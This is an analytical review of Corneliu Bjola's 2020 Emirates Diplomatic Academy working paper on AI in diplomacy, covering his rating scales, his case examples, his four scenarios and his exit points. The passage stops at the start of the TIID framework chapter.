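# Corneliu Bjola's "Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (Emirates Diplomatic Academy, 2020)

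## How the paper came about, 2019 to January 2020

*Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Corneliu Bjola, is a working paper on how foreign ministries could use artificial intelligence (AI). Bjola teaches diplomatic studies at the University of Oxford, and the Emirates Diplomatic Academy in Abu Dhabi published the paper in January 2020. He concludes that AI was developed enough, at least in concept, to support diplomats' decisions in a wide range of tasks. He expects it to automate routine tasks eventually, but he expects ministries to keep it out of strategic decisions for technical and ethical reasons. He sees the best opportunities in international negotiations and consular services (the help that embassies and consulates give to individuals and firms). The paper ends with the TIID framework, a four-step method for designing AI tools.

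### Bjola, his project and the Academy

Bjola was then an associate professor and head of the Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group, which studies how digital technology changes the conduct of diplomacy. (He is now Professor of Digital Diplomacy, according to St Cross College's profile *Corneliu Bjola*.) Much of his earlier work dealt with social media and propaganda, including two co-edited books, *Digital Diplomacy* (2015) and *Countering Online Propaganda and Violent Extremism* (2018). According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's profile *Corneliu Bjola*, he has also worked as a consultant or trainer for foreign ministries and diplomatic academies in Britain, Germany, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), among others. This work may have led to the paper's publication in Abu Dhabi.

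The paper belongs to a larger project, "Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence: Evolution or Revolution?", on how AI might affect consular affairs, crisis communication, public diplomacy and international negotiations. Bjola presented this work at a Harvard seminar. The Belfer Center's *AI and Diplomacy* summarises the seminar but doesn't give its date. He began with modest uses, such as better consular services and a clearer picture of world affairs, then discussed using AI to spot disinformation campaigns before they start and identify geopolitical risks. He also described foreign ministries' different approaches to AI, with some bringing in architects to design their applications, and pointed to the gap in power between countries with advanced AI and those still developing it.

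The project was supposed to become a book. The United Nations System Staff College's *Corneliu Bjola* profile called it a "new book project", and the USC profile, which lists his contributions up to February 2023, still describes him as working on it. The book seems never to have appeared. The University of Oxford's *Corneliu Bjola* page lists publications as late as 2025 but no such title. This evidence is limited because the list also omits the Emirates paper and two edited volumes mentioned in the biography above it. Still, it would be odd for both his department and his college to leave out a monograph on the subject he is now best known for. Oxford does list shorter work on AI, including a working paper on crisis management and an article on generative AI.

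The publisher, the Emirates Diplomatic Academy, is an autonomous federal body of the UAE that trains diplomats and does research. It dates from 2014, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), and got its statute from the UAE Government's *Federal Law No. (15) of 2016*. In February 2021 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, renamed it the Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy after the UAE president's diplomatic adviser, as Gulf Today reported in *Sheikh Mohamed renames Emirates Diplomatic Academy to Anwar Gargash Diplomatic Academy* (2021).

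At least two experts in the field review each of the Academy's working papers, and this one carries a disclaimer that the views are Bjola's and not those of the Academy or the UAE government. The reviewers missed an inconsistency in the name of the paper's framework, which is "SIIT" on the contents page but "TIID" in the chapter itself. The S is probably left over from a draft in which the first step was "service" rather than "task", since one of the paper's summaries still calls that step "service improvement".

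### What Bjola means by diplomacy and by AI

Bjola's paper is about diplomacy, and much of it depends on a distinction between diplomacy and foreign policy that everyday speech blurs. He defines foreign policy as the strategy a state chooses to pursue its interests, including which alliances to make, what kind of trade agreements to seek, and what to press for in international bodies. Diplomacy is the set of processes that carry out that strategy, namely representation, communication and negotiation. A government that decides it wants a trade agreement is making foreign policy, and the officials who then negotiate it are doing diplomacy.

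Their consular services cover emergency passports, visas, certified documents, travel advice, information for firms that want to do business in the home country, and occasionally the rescue of citizens caught in a crisis. Public diplomacy, another branch of their work, is a government's effort to inform and influence the public of another country. In *Public Diplomacy in the Digital Age*, Bjola, Cassidy and Manor describe it more warmly as "building bridges with foreign publics".

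Bjola's working definition of AI is computers that process large volumes of data with sophisticated algorithms to simulate human reasoning or behaviour. He divides the field by how the machine acquires its knowledge. In the older, *symbolic* approach, people write the rules. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by applying human-designed rules to each position. An *expert system* works similarly, combining a database about some subject with rules for solving problems roughly as a human specialist would. Because people wrote the rules, they can also inspect them and see how the machine reached its answer. However, the system cannot cope with new circumstances until somebody rewrites the rules.

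In *machine learning*, by contrast, the programmer supplies data, and the machine finds statistical patterns in it without explicit instructions for the task. *Deep learning* is a form of machine learning that uses layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. AlphaZero, a Google program, was given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, started from random play, and eventually defeated a champion program in each game. Bjola notes that it is hard to tell how such systems reach their decisions, that they do poorly on cases unlike their training data, and that they need a great deal of that data. He also mentions hybrids that try to combine the strengths of both approaches.

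Bjola's argument relies on expert systems, though readers in 2026 will tend to skip them as history. The experimental evidence he cites about which decisions a machine can take over comes from a study of expert systems in business, published in 2000.

He then sorts AI by breadth. *Narrow* AI performs a single task within the limits of its dataset, like a chatbot that answers questions about visas, and he puts every application of the time in this class. *General* AI would show the whole range of human abilities, including abstract thought and decisions under uncertainty. To show what lies between a chatbot and a mind, he borrows a ladder of four types and applies it to a fictional Ambassador Jane Doe, who is chairing a United Nations committee on disarmament:

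- A *reactive* assistant looks up facts on the agenda when she asks.
- One with *limited memory* follows the conversation and offers advice unprompted.
- One with a *theory of mind*, meaning an ability to infer what others believe and intend, remembers earlier meetings and advises her on the other delegations' strategies.
- A *self-aware* machine could probably replace her and chair the meeting itself.

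The last level is the doubtful one, because Bjola asserts without argument that general AI would need some form of self-awareness or consciousness to operate fully. Chairing a committee requires competence and the other delegates' consent to take rulings from a machine, but it doesn't obviously require consciousness. By tying broad ability to consciousness, he makes general AI look further away than it would if he defined it by ability alone.

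### Three reports and what Bjola found missing

By 2019 people who train and advise diplomats were already talking about AI. According to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *AI's Diplomacy Disruption* (2019), it was a hot topic that February at Diplocamp, an annual meeting on digital diplomacy that the Dutch foreign ministry hosted in Brussels. Academic work lagged behind, and Bjola complains that it had no clear analytical focus, so he builds mainly on three reports from outside universities.

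The report closest to Bjola's subject came from DiploFoundation, an organisation based in Geneva. Finland's foreign ministry had commissioned it, and more than 150 diplomats, officials, researchers and journalists attended its launch on 28 January 2019 (Höne and Chivot, 2019, *Event Recap*). The report distinguishes three ways in which AI matters to diplomats. AI is a *topic* they have to negotiate about, in areas from the economy and security to human rights. It can also be a *tool* for their daily tasks, and it changes the *environment* they work in, perhaps even reshaping the international order.

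Bjola accepts the three categories but says that only AI as a tool falls within diplomacy, while AI as a topic and as an environment have more to do with foreign policy. This is a sensible way to narrow a forty-page paper, but it is less convincing as a criticism of DiploFoundation, even on his own definitions. If diplomacy consists of representation, communication and negotiation, then a diplomat who negotiates an agreement on AI is practising it. Bjola also discusses the environment himself when he worries that AI surveillance could leave embassies unable to trust that anything they do is private.

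The German report is *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy* (2018), by Scott, Heumann and Lorenz, from the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (now Interface). They tell foreign ministries to start planning at once for AI's effects in three areas: economic disruption, security and autonomous weapons, and democracy and ethics. They recommend small steps in the short term that build on what ministries had learned from "cyber-foreign policy", their earlier effort to deal with the internet. Bjola credits them with keeping foreign policy goals and diplomatic responses apart, but objects that they never properly explain how a ministry would develop the responses.

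Scott and colleagues were deliberately cautious, though. Their report grew out of a September 2017 workshop that the think tank ran with the German foreign ministry. They explain that institutions work under political, budgetary, bureaucratic and staffing constraints, so they chose a pragmatic proposal that relies on the existing tools of diplomacy and left deeper change for later. They were answering a different question from Bjola's, even if their proposal can seem too timid.

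He is kindest to the third report, which Michael Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2018 for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Unlike the others, it describes actual uses: translation that helps governments talk to foreign publics, image recognition to protect embassies, help with monitoring elections and with peacekeeping, and software that flags irregular payments so that aid money does not go astray. Bjola makes no specific complaint about it, but he includes it in his general verdict that current research is "rather limited in its practical vision and analytical depth". He sets out to answer questions that even a good list of uses leaves open, namely why AI should suit one task better than another and what might make a ministry give up halfway.

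### The Elcano version and the January paper

The argument first appeared in a much shorter form on 14 October 2019, when the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, published a seven-page article by Bjola (2019), also titled *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy then ran a still shorter adaptation on its blog. A matching entry in the center's listing *digital diplomacy and new technology* is dated 31 October 2019. The print version of the post is dated 22 February 2024, so a citation copied from it would read Bjola (2024), *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, but that date is almost certainly the day somebody printed the page.

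Bjola probably cut the October article for Elcano out of a longer draft, rather than writing the article first and expanding it over the winter. In a footnote to the January paper he calls the Elcano text "a shorter version of this argument", and other notes, in parts of the paper that the article lacks, cite websites he consulted on 30 May and 3 June 2019. One of the invented cases also suggests that he adapted the article from the longer text. In the January paper, an embassy in London has £25,000 to spend on a public diplomacy campaign. In the Elcano article, the embassy is in Madrid and hopes to attract Spanish students, but its budget is still in pounds.

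The article leaves out most of the theory. The January paper has a full chapter on the kinds of decision, analysis and knowledge a machine can handle, and its table of ratings for the four areas of diplomatic work is based on that chapter. The article covers the same four areas without the ratings. It also lacks the TIID framework and has only traces of what Bjola calls exit points, the conditions that might lead a ministry to limit, postpone or abandon AI. He closes the article with the thought that enthusiasm will fade if costs stay high relative to results, and he mentions in passing the condition that hostile parties must not have tampered with a negotiator's AI system. The January paper includes both points in a long discussion that also covers the arms race, ethics and surveillance.

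Bjola's treatment of the three reports also became sharper. In October he cites the DiploFoundation report to support the complaint that the debate lacks clear terms. In January he makes the complaint himself, blames the confusion of diplomacy with foreign policy, and uses the DiploFoundation report as his example. He also criticizes the German report, which he had not done in October, and introduces the American report with "by contrast" instead of "in the same vein".

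For a ministry deciding where to begin, the most important difference between the two versions is which areas they list for AI. In both, Bjola writes that AI's future in diplomacy should look bright if it can show consistent value by giving reliable help in certain areas. The article lists consular services, crisis management, public diplomacy and international negotiations, while the January paper lists only consular services and international negotiations. If the long draft did come first, Bjola may have shortened the list because he had no room in seven pages to explain why the areas differ, rather than because he lost confidence between October and January. The two texts do differ in substance on public diplomacy, however. In the article, Bjola describes the digital diplomat's everyday decisions as structured, because they follow well-tested principles for reaching an audience, and he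 thinks structured decisions suit AI best. The January paper omits this passage.

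## Which diplomatic tasks the paper thought AI could help with

Bjola expects a foreign ministry to adopt AI where it clearly improves a particular task, and then to use that task as a testing ground for further uses. He calls the conditions that make a ministry receptive to AI *entry points*, and looks for them by asking how structured a task's decisions are, what kind of analysis it needs, and what kind of knowledge an AI system would have to contain. He then rates AI's potential as strong for consular services and international negotiations, and medium for crisis management and public diplomacy.

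### The three scales

A *structured* decision is routine and follows clear, stable rules, such as whether a passport application is complete. An *unstructured* decision is new and has no clear-cut alternatives, so it depends on somebody's judgement. *Semi-structured* decisions fall in between. Bjola assumes the more structured a decision is, the better machines can handle it.

Bjola sorts the analysis AI could do into four levels taken from the consultancy Gartner. Descriptive analytics establishes what happened, diagnostic analytics why it happened, predictive analytics what will happen, and prescriptive analytics what to do about it. Software that sifts documents and alerts a United Nations diplomat to the relevant ones before a meeting is descriptive. Judging how seriously to take another government's signals during a crisis is diagnostic, and forecasting unrest in an embassy's host country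 is predictive. For the prescriptive level, he imagines software that combines information about an earthquake, a head of state's trip abroad and recent protests, and warns the embassy in that country to expect a rush of visa applications. But that is a forecast, since the embassy still has to decide how to respond. Bjola is often loose about the boundaries between these levels, which matters for his later ratings.

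The scale for knowledge comes from a 2019 study of healthcare robots by Pee, Pan and Cui. Bjola carries it over to diplomacy with the example of a negotiation:

| Knowledge in the system | What the system could do in a negotiation | Effect on people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative (know-what) | Collect and store public information about each party's position | Automates work and saves physical effort ("expediting") |
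| Procedural (know-how) | Retrieve relevant information by criteria the negotiators set | Assists work and saves mental effort ("equipping") |
| Conditional (know-when) | Recognise a possible breakthrough and supply information that could help bring it about | Completes work autonomously ("emancipation") |
| Teleological (know-why) | Understand what the talks are for, such as ending a conflict or limiting climate change | Extends human thinking ("expansion") |

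The robot study's categories don't fit negotiation very well. Know-when goes with autonomous work because a robot that can detect when to act can then finish the job itself. In Bjola's example, the system detects a possible breakthrough and passes information to a negotiator, who still has to do the negotiating.

He uses each scale for a different purpose. The structure of decisions shows whether AI is relevant to a task, and the kind of analytics shows what it could contribute. The kind of knowledge affects whether staff would accept the system, because he thinks some kinds help people work with a machine while others make it a competitor. He adds that a society's general attitude to science and technology could strengthen or weaken all of this, but he doesn't include it in the ratings.

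### Evidence from a business game

Only the scale for decisions has experimental support in the paper. That support comes from *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels* (2000), in which Edwards, Duan and Robins reviewed many years of commercial experience with expert systems and added a "pilot experiment". They built two systems in the same domain for the experiment, one to replace a decision-maker and one to advise.

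The experiment appears to be the one that Duan carried out as a doctoral student under Edwards and Robins and described in *The use of expert systems for decision making in organizations* (1993). Duan used a business game that simulates a manufacturing company because it allowed more control than a real firm would. A system called EXGAME ran the company with little human intervention, and Duan tested it several times against human rivals. A second system, ADGAME, advised human players. According to *Experiences with EXGAME* (1998), students normally play the game, and there was no real expert whose rules the builders could copy, so they developed EXGAME partly by experimenting. EXGAME beat human players at operational decisions, the day-to-day running of the company, but replacing people at the strategic level proved impractical.

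Edwards and colleagues concluded that expert systems could replace people in operational and tactical decisions but had limitations in strategic ones. This agrees with Bjola's assumption, since he treats operational decisions as highly structured, tactical ones as structured and strategic ones as unstructured, but it is weak evidence for a claim about foreign ministries. Duan reported success at the operational level and difficulty at the strategic level, so the finding about tactical decisions may come more from the review of commercial experience than from the game.

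Bjola also leaves out that the advisory system did not save its users any time, which is awkward for him. The system that replaced users did make decision-making more efficient. *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* (1995) gives more detail from two experiments with ADGAME. When players could choose whether to use the system, many were reluctant, especially the "worst" potential users. They doubted that it would help them learn or make them more confident in their decisions. They expected it only to save time, which it did not do, though it did seem to make them more effective.

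Bjola lists speed among the main benefits of AI for diplomacy, and he expects ministries to introduce it in a supporting role first. But on the evidence he cites, a ministry that did so would get better decisions but no faster ones, and the staff who most needed help would be the least willing to use it. A newer system that searches documents is very different from ADGAME, so perhaps the disappointing result doesn't apply to it, but then the improvement in decisions probably doesn't either.

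### Advice on policy

Some of Bjola's most ambitious ideas concern policy analysis, or help with deciding what to do, although it isn't one of the four areas he rates. He draws on a 1992 article by Edwards for four roles an expert system could play. An *assistant* performs a specific task when the decision-maker asks. A *critic* reviews finished work for accuracy, consistency and completeness. A system that gives a *second opinion* does the whole task separately so that the decision-maker can compare results. A *consultant* offers advice based on the information it receives.

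Of the four versions of Ambassador Jane Doe's AI helper, the reactive one is an assistant in this sense and the next two are consultants. The self-aware one could replace her, so it is no longer an adviser. Neither these versions nor the systems in Bjola's other examples act as critics or give second opinions. That is a pity, because these may be the safest roles to start with. In both, the diplomat still does the work and can check the AI's output against it.

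Bjola argues that AI could advise officials who make foreign policy. Citing a textbook by Mintz and DeRouen, he notes that these officials are short of time, work with unreliable or ambiguous information, and rely on mental shortcuts and past experience. AI might give them more options by processing more information faster.

Bjola also cites an early attempt to model foreign policy decisions. In 1982 Paul Anderson and Stuart Thorson argued that causes alone cannot explain foreign policy, because governments act for purposes, and that AI might combine explanations based on causes with those based on purposes. They discussed two simulations, one of Saudi policy and one of President Kennedy's decisions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

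Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, describes how the programs worked. In the Cuban simulation, 63 rules represented Kennedy's beliefs about cause and effect in international affairs. A user entered a Soviet action or a piece of advice in sentence-like form, and the program searched for an option that would lead towards an acceptable state of the world. Once the program had reproduced the early stages of the crisis, the researchers varied factors such as the Soviets' aversion to risk to see whether the outcome would change. In the Saudi simulation, equations tracked oil production, crops and population month by month, while 109 rules represented the government and adjusted production to meet its goals. The vocabulary had 23 nouns, 19 verbs and 17 actors.

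Bjola says these simulations gave Anderson and Thorson's view "tentative empirical support", but they are weak evidence that the program could give good advice. The people who wrote Kennedy's rules already knew what Kennedy had done, so it is not very surprising that the program could reproduce his choice. The program's choice also depended on the order in which it considered the alternatives. The designers wanted this, because real decision-makers often settle for the first acceptable option, but Mallery says Anderson and Thorson also saw it as a weakness. It would be a serious weakness in a program meant to advise a president, since considering the same options in a different order could change the recommendation. Mallery found no system in the field that was ready for practical use in 1988, and Bjola concedes that little progress had followed.

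### How the ratings work

Bjola's table of ratings gives each area of work ticks on the three scales. According to a note, the overall rating is a judgement of how smoothly a ministry could adopt AI in that area, not a count of the ticks. Structured decisions, descriptive analytics and declarative knowledge make adoption easier, while semi-structured or unstructured decisions, predictive analytics and conditional knowledge make it harder. Readers therefore can't recompute the ratings and have to judge them by the reasons he gives for each area.

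Bjola is inconsistent about which kind of knowledge is the best place to start. He names procedural knowledge in the summary and "equipping" in the main text, which amount to the same thing by his own definitions. But in the note to the table he names declarative knowledge, and building a machine that stores facts is different from building one that helps a diplomat think.

The ticks don't explain the ratings very well either. For descriptive analytics, crisis management gets two ticks, as many as each of the areas he rates strong, and public diplomacy gets one. For procedural knowledge, consular services get two ticks and every other area, including negotiations, gets one. Know-why, the kind of knowledge Anderson and Thorson thought essential for explaining foreign policy, gets no ticks.

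### Consular services: strong

Bjola calls consular work a "low-hanging fruit" for AI because it is mostly repetitive and follows stable procedures. AI could automate the routine parts and help staff with the rest. It could also find patterns that staff might miss, such as how demand varies by place, time of year and kind of applicant.

Bjola gives the example of an imaginary consulate that has faced uneven demand for emergency passports, visas and business certificates for five years. The consulate has a growing backlog, a bad reputation and a tense relationship with its ministry. An AI system analyses the five years of data and predicts that demand will peak in August, May and December. The predictions for August and May are correct, but the one for December is wrong. The system recalibrates with the new data, and its next predictions help the staff manage requests better. The ministry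 then introduces the system at other consulates with similar problems.

Bjola deserves credit for including a mistake by the AI system in his invented example. But he calls the system's work descriptive analytics when it is plainly a forecast, and a few pages earlier he says that visa work will hardly need predictive modelling. The forecast is also very modest. Five years of records include only five Augusts, which a clerk could average in a spreadsheet. To show that AI was worth buying, Bjola would need to compare the system with the clerk, or with what the consulate's staff already knew about their busy months.

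Bjola's real examples are chatbots for visa applications, legal aid for refugees and consular registration. Two of them, Visabot and a chatbot already known for overturning parking fines, serve applicants rather than consulates. For registration, he cites a Singapore news story headlined "Most Singaporeans Do Not E-Register before Travelling".

The high rating for consular work seems reasonable because consulates handle many similar cases under written rules, and staff can check a sample of the results. The rating is harder to defend for the most advanced use Bjola suggests, a system that completes passport renewals autonomously. On his own scale, that requires "know-when", which he describes as difficult for AI.

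### Crisis management: medium

In a crisis, AI could help diplomats understand what is happening and identify likely trends. Bjola rates this area lower because the decisions are only semi-structured. Many ministries have plans ready, but events seldom follow them. He also considers machine learning opaque and weak on unfamiliar cases, and he adds the risk of hidden bias, citing a 2019 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Since somebody will have to answer for any mistakes, he concludes that AI can work here only if it is used to improve the information diplomats get while humans keep control of the decisions.

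Control over the decision gives only limited protection if the information is wrong. Diplomats have little time in a crisis, as Bjola says, and an opaque system is hard to check even without time pressure. An official who approves an evacuation route using a faulty map of the fighting has only formal control. Meaningful human control would require another source of information and enough time to consult it.

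Bjola's real example is a system that the German Federal Foreign Office was developing to detect likely crises, from pandemics to global migration flows, using public data on social, economic and political developments. He presents it as a promising way to help people make sense of a crisis and cope with it. But an early-warning system is used before a crisis, when analysts may have weeks to examine an alert and a false alarm does relatively little harm. Success at this would be weak evidence of how well AI could help an embassy once fighting had started.

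### Public diplomacy: medium

Digital diplomats want foreign audiences to notice their messages, pay attention to them and keep following. Bjola thinks AI could work out what makes a message effective and compare different ways of reaching people.

Bjola's imaginary embassy in London can afford only one campaign with its £25,000. It could encourage British students to study in its home country, show off the two countries' military relationship, or attract British investment. An AI system first uses social media data to measure how much interest the public takes in each topic and whether the reaction is positive, negative or neutral. It then looks for the reasons for that reaction, such as the format of a message or the influence of particular people, and estimates how likely the public is to react. Finally, it runs simulations to find which campaign would have the strongest impact.

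This example covers more of the analytics ladder than the consulate one does. In the last step, the embassy wants to know which campaign gives the best return on investment, but the possible returns are students, military goodwill and money. A simulation can't rank these until somebody decides how much each is worth relative to the others, which is a question of foreign policy. Social media may also be a poor guide to the investment campaign, because its audience could be a few dozen company directors who never post about it. Bjola doesn't say whether the £25,000 has to pay for the AI as well.

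His main reservation is that he expects AI to gradually automate most of a digital diplomat's work, making the machine and the diplomat competitors, though he adds that ministries short of money might welcome this. It is odd to hold this against public diplomacy alone. He writes in his design chapter that consular chatbots replace the work of humans, yet he credits consular services with knowledge that "favours collaboration". If the threat to jobs makes people resist AI, it should lower the ratings for both public diplomacy and consular services.

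### International negotiations: strong

The high rating for negotiations depends on one tool, the Cognitive Trade Advisor, which answers questions about rules of origin. These rules determine which country a product counts as coming from, and so what duty an importer pays under a trade agreement. Bjola describes the advisor as an IBM tool that covers existing agreements, customs duties and the other side's negotiating profile. He says it provides insight that would take an experienced team days or possibly weeks to produce, but stresses that it does not negotiate or make decisions, "or at least not yet".

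Negotiators needed such a tool because trade agreements had grown much longer. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body and a partner in the project, compared two American agreements. The 1985 agreement with Israel has fewer than 8,000 words, and the 2004 agreement with Singapore has about 70,000. UNCTAD's evidence that AI could do this work came from outside trade, in a test on five non-disclosure agreements. An AI system found risks with 94% accuracy in 26 seconds, while 20 lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes.

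The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) led the Advisor project and developed the tool with IBM. When it launched the Advisor at the World Trade Organization in October 2018, ICC (2018) called it a prototype, built from about 700 pages of agreements that Canada and the South American bloc Mercosur had signed with other partners. According to UNCTAD, the plan was to test it on the talks between Canada and Mercosur. According to Digital Watch's *Shaping an intelligent tech and trade initiative* (2018), ICC Brazil's director said at the launch that the tool covered only rules of origin so far, and audience members asked who owned the data and whether negotiators could trust the tool. ICC Brazil won an award for the Advisor the following year, but ICC (2019) still described what it would do for delegates and gave no results from actual talks. Bjola presents the Advisor as proof that AI has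 "already started to disrupt this field", without mentioning that it was a prototype or that it lacked results.

Bjola also expects the Advisor to give negotiators a competitive advantage. But speakers at its launch hoped it would help poorer countries with small delegations catch up, and an UNCTAD economist said the technology and data should be available to everyone. If every delegation had the tool, it would save them all time without giving any of them an edge.

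Bjola cautions that in less structured talks, such as climate negotiations or those on the proposed Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace, the parties dispute the facts and what they mean, so negotiators can have less confidence in the data and need more human judgement. This caveat is sensible, but it covers much of what people normally mean by international negotiations. Even in trade talks, a delegation can use the Advisor to look up which rule of origin Canada accepted in an earlier agreement, but whether to offer Canada the same rule now, and what to ask for in return, is not a structured decision.

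Bjola seems to have seen this when he introduced the scales, since he says there that simulations and prescriptive analytics would serve negotiations better. By the end of the chapter, he says instead that most decisions in the area rely on established procedures and need only a basic form of interaction with the machine. That fairly describes looking things up in treaties, and a strong rating makes sense for that work, but his own scales suggest a medium rating at best for the bargaining itself.

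## Evolution or revolution, and the paper's advice to ministries

The larger project behind the paper had "Evolution or Revolution?" in its title. Bjola doesn't give a one-word answer, but most of what he predicts is evolution, with AI improving step by step and people still in charge of strategy. His view of how AI would help diplomats also fits evolution better than revolution. He thinks they could go on doing their traditional work without AI, and that AI would mainly help them think, make them more effective and save them time.

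### The use he calls "potentially revolutionary"

Bjola reserves the phrase "potentially revolutionary" for a system that would constantly revise its advice by cycling through the four levels of analytics from his ratings. It would describe a situation, diagnose the causes, predict what comes next and recommend a response, then start again once somebody had acted and the situation had changed.

An imagined crisis in the Belfer Center's *AI Powered Diplomacy* (2025) comes close to this. China is holding a Philippine ship, and an AI platform at the US State Department detects that Chinese propaganda hasn't mentioned the incident, which leaves room for a quiet solution. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's staff use the platform's simulations to draft messages and arrange calls with Japan and Australia. Rubio approves a statement that doesn't name China, and the ship is free by the time he lands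 in Berlin. The scenario helps illustrate what Bjola had in mind, but its outcome is invented too, so it isn't evidence that the platform's advice would work.

Advice on how to respond to China is highly strategic, and Bjola expects ministries to keep AI out of strategic decisions. He could reply that the system only advises and officials still decide, but he makes "action" part of the loop without saying who takes it. If an official has to approve every round, the loop can go no faster than the official can read and think. Without that approval, the ministry has let AI into strategic decisions. So the revolutionary version seems to need ministries to relax a restriction that he expects them to keep.

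In the main text he is also less confident than in the summary, and lists the loop among the things "we don't yet know" AI can do. He points out that we can judge the Industrial Revolution because we know what followed it, but with AI we can't tell whether we are looking at "the trunk of an elephant or the tail of a mouse". Almost six years later, in *Technology diplomacy and transforming the global order*, Bjola (2025) called technology diplomacy "not simply an evolution" but a redefinition of diplomatic practice. That claim is about how technology shapes power between states, so it doesn't settle how AI tools will change a ministry's own work.

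### The AI effect

The expectation of gradual improvement comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by a Stanford study panel. Grosz and Stone (2018) explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the panel concentrated on specialised AI for particular applications and left aside general intelligence, which it thought was much further off. Bjola applies the expectation more widely, to the whole effort to build AI that matches and possibly surpasses human reasoning.

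He takes the *AI effect* from the same report. People get used to a new AI technology, stop thinking of it as AI, and apply the name to newer technology. A diplomat who relies on automatic translation every day may think of it as ordinary software and so say in a survey that the embassy doesn't use AI.

Bjola uses the effect to explain why expectations keep moving, but it also makes his question, whether AI brings evolution or revolution, harder to answer. If staff only count the newest tool as AI, they could report that AI has changed very little even after a series of tools has changed most of their work. To find out, a ministry would have to compare its current work with its work in a fixed year, for example by checking who handled visa queries in 2019 and how long they took.

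### Four scenarios

Since he can't say how far AI will go, Bjola sets out four scenarios and attaches an open question to each:

| Scenario | What it would mean for diplomacy | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists | AI gives excellent help of every kind, such as telling a diplomat in mid-negotiation where each proposal would probably lead | How will diplomats decide if the other side may have tampered with the system? |
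| Pessimists | Ministries trust the AI over their own diplomats at post, and governments may respond by restricting it | Will there be a race to the bottom if some countries regulate less than others? |
| Pragmatists | AI develops under close supervision, and a human vets all its recommendations in a crisis | Can this last if faster progress makes AI harder to explain? |
| Doubters | AI has little real influence on decisions, especially through prediction or advice | What does a ministry lose if it wrongly ignores AI? |

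The four scenarios come from Makridakis's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution*, a 2017 paper about the future of humanity, not diplomacy. Its optimists expect brains connected to the cloud and perhaps immortality, while its pessimists worry that people will end up as computers' pets. The pragmatists' best example is chess, where humans using laptops were at the time stronger than either humans or computers alone. Makridakis thinks the doubters' criticisms may have been valid in the last century but no longer hold given recent developments in AI. Bjola omits this judgement.

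Bjola calls his four questions "unknown unknowns", Donald Rumsfeld's phrase for things we don't know that we don't know. They are known unknowns, because he can state them. The distinction matters a little, because a ministry can prepare for all four. For instance, it can test its systems for tampering or keep a source of information that doesn't depend on them.

Bjola's account of how the scenarios relate to AI progress has a more serious problem. He says breakthroughs would favour the optimists and perhaps the pragmatists, while slow progress and error-prone systems would support the doubters or the pessimists. But his pessimists fear AI so good that ministries prefer it to their own diplomats, so slow progress would reassure them. He seems to have merged two kinds of pessimism, one about whether AI will work and another about what happens if it does.

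The scenarios can also overlap. A ministry could have the optimists' excellent system and the pragmatists' human vetting and still have to worry about tampering. Bjola's forecast, in which AI assists and humans are in charge of strategy, is closest to the pragmatists'.

The race to the bottom is a useful addition to Bjola's source. In *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution*, Makridakis and Michailidis (2025) admit that the 2017 paper neglected geopolitical rivalry over AI and underestimated how quickly large language models would rise. Bjola also underestimated the speed of that rise, but his question about regulation at least addresses the rivalry.

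### Why a ministry might stop

Bjola's exit points are the reasons a ministry might hold back from AI or give it up. He again uses the four open questions as examples, but changes the meaning of "opportunity cost" from what a ministry loses by ignoring AI, as in the doubters' scenario, to what it gives up to pay for AI. Research, implementation and training may take money from other priorities.

Bjola thinks this cost could be daunting for the foreign services of small countries, which may want to see a clear return first. However, RSIS's *The Role of AI in Modern Diplomacy* (2025) describes AI as a valuable tool for helping small states like Singapore look ahead and cope with a more volatile world. Both could be right, because a small service has fewer people to read everything and so may gain more from each tool, even if the cost is daunting. But Singapore is rich, so it isn't a good guide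 to what a small, poor country can afford.

He then describes four broader developments that could lead to an exit. One is a loss of confidence if AI doesn't deliver what its supporters promised. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he recounts AI's "seasons of hope and despair". The Dartmouth College work of the 1950s was followed by an "AI winter" of reduced funding. Japan's Fifth Generation project spread expert systems in the early 1980s, but the field then stagnated again. This history raises a doubt about his own argument, because his experimental evidence comes from expert systems, which lost their early support.

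Military rivalry could have a similar effect. As civilian and defence research on AI grow closer, governments might come to see civilian AI as a security risk and restrict it, including in diplomacy. Bjola cites Paul Scharre's warning that simply believing there is a race could push countries to rush unsafe systems into use. Bjola expects rivalry to slow the adoption of AI in diplomacy rather than block it. He doesn't consider that rivalry might speed up adoption, though a government that believes it is in a race may well tell its foreign ministry to hurry too.

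One of Bjola's ethical concerns is that if diplomats rely too much on AI in a crisis or a negotiation, it becomes unclear who answers for the decision. Another is that AI will let governments monitor and control their citizens far more closely. He suggests that trade agreements involving AI may need extra legal scrutiny, as arms exports to conflict zones do. The risk of surveillance is a good reason for a country to be careful about what it sells, but less obviously a reason for its foreign ministry to give up a tool for searching treaties.

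Finally, constant monitoring inside a ministry could expose diplomats to political pressure, and monitoring by other countries could make every embassy suspicious of its hosts. Bjola thinks diplomats might respond by containing or even sabotaging AI in their own work. Sabotage could make sense against a ministry that spies on its staff, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government from watching an embassy, and an embassy that stopped using AI might be worse at detecting the surveillance.

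Bjola scores the entry points with ticks and overall ratings but doesn't score the exit points. He doesn't say how likely they are, which would justify delaying a project and which would justify giving it up, or whether they apply more to some areas of work than others. Without this information, a ministry that agrees with all his warnings may still not know whether to cancel a project.

### The TIID framework

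The last chapter turns to how a ministry should design an AI tool. Bjola advises it to start from the service it wants to improve and not from the technology, so that it doesn't end up with something of doubtful practical value. His TIID framework has four steps: task, innovation, integration and deployment. (Besides the leftover "SIIT", the contents page places the worked example five pages too early.)

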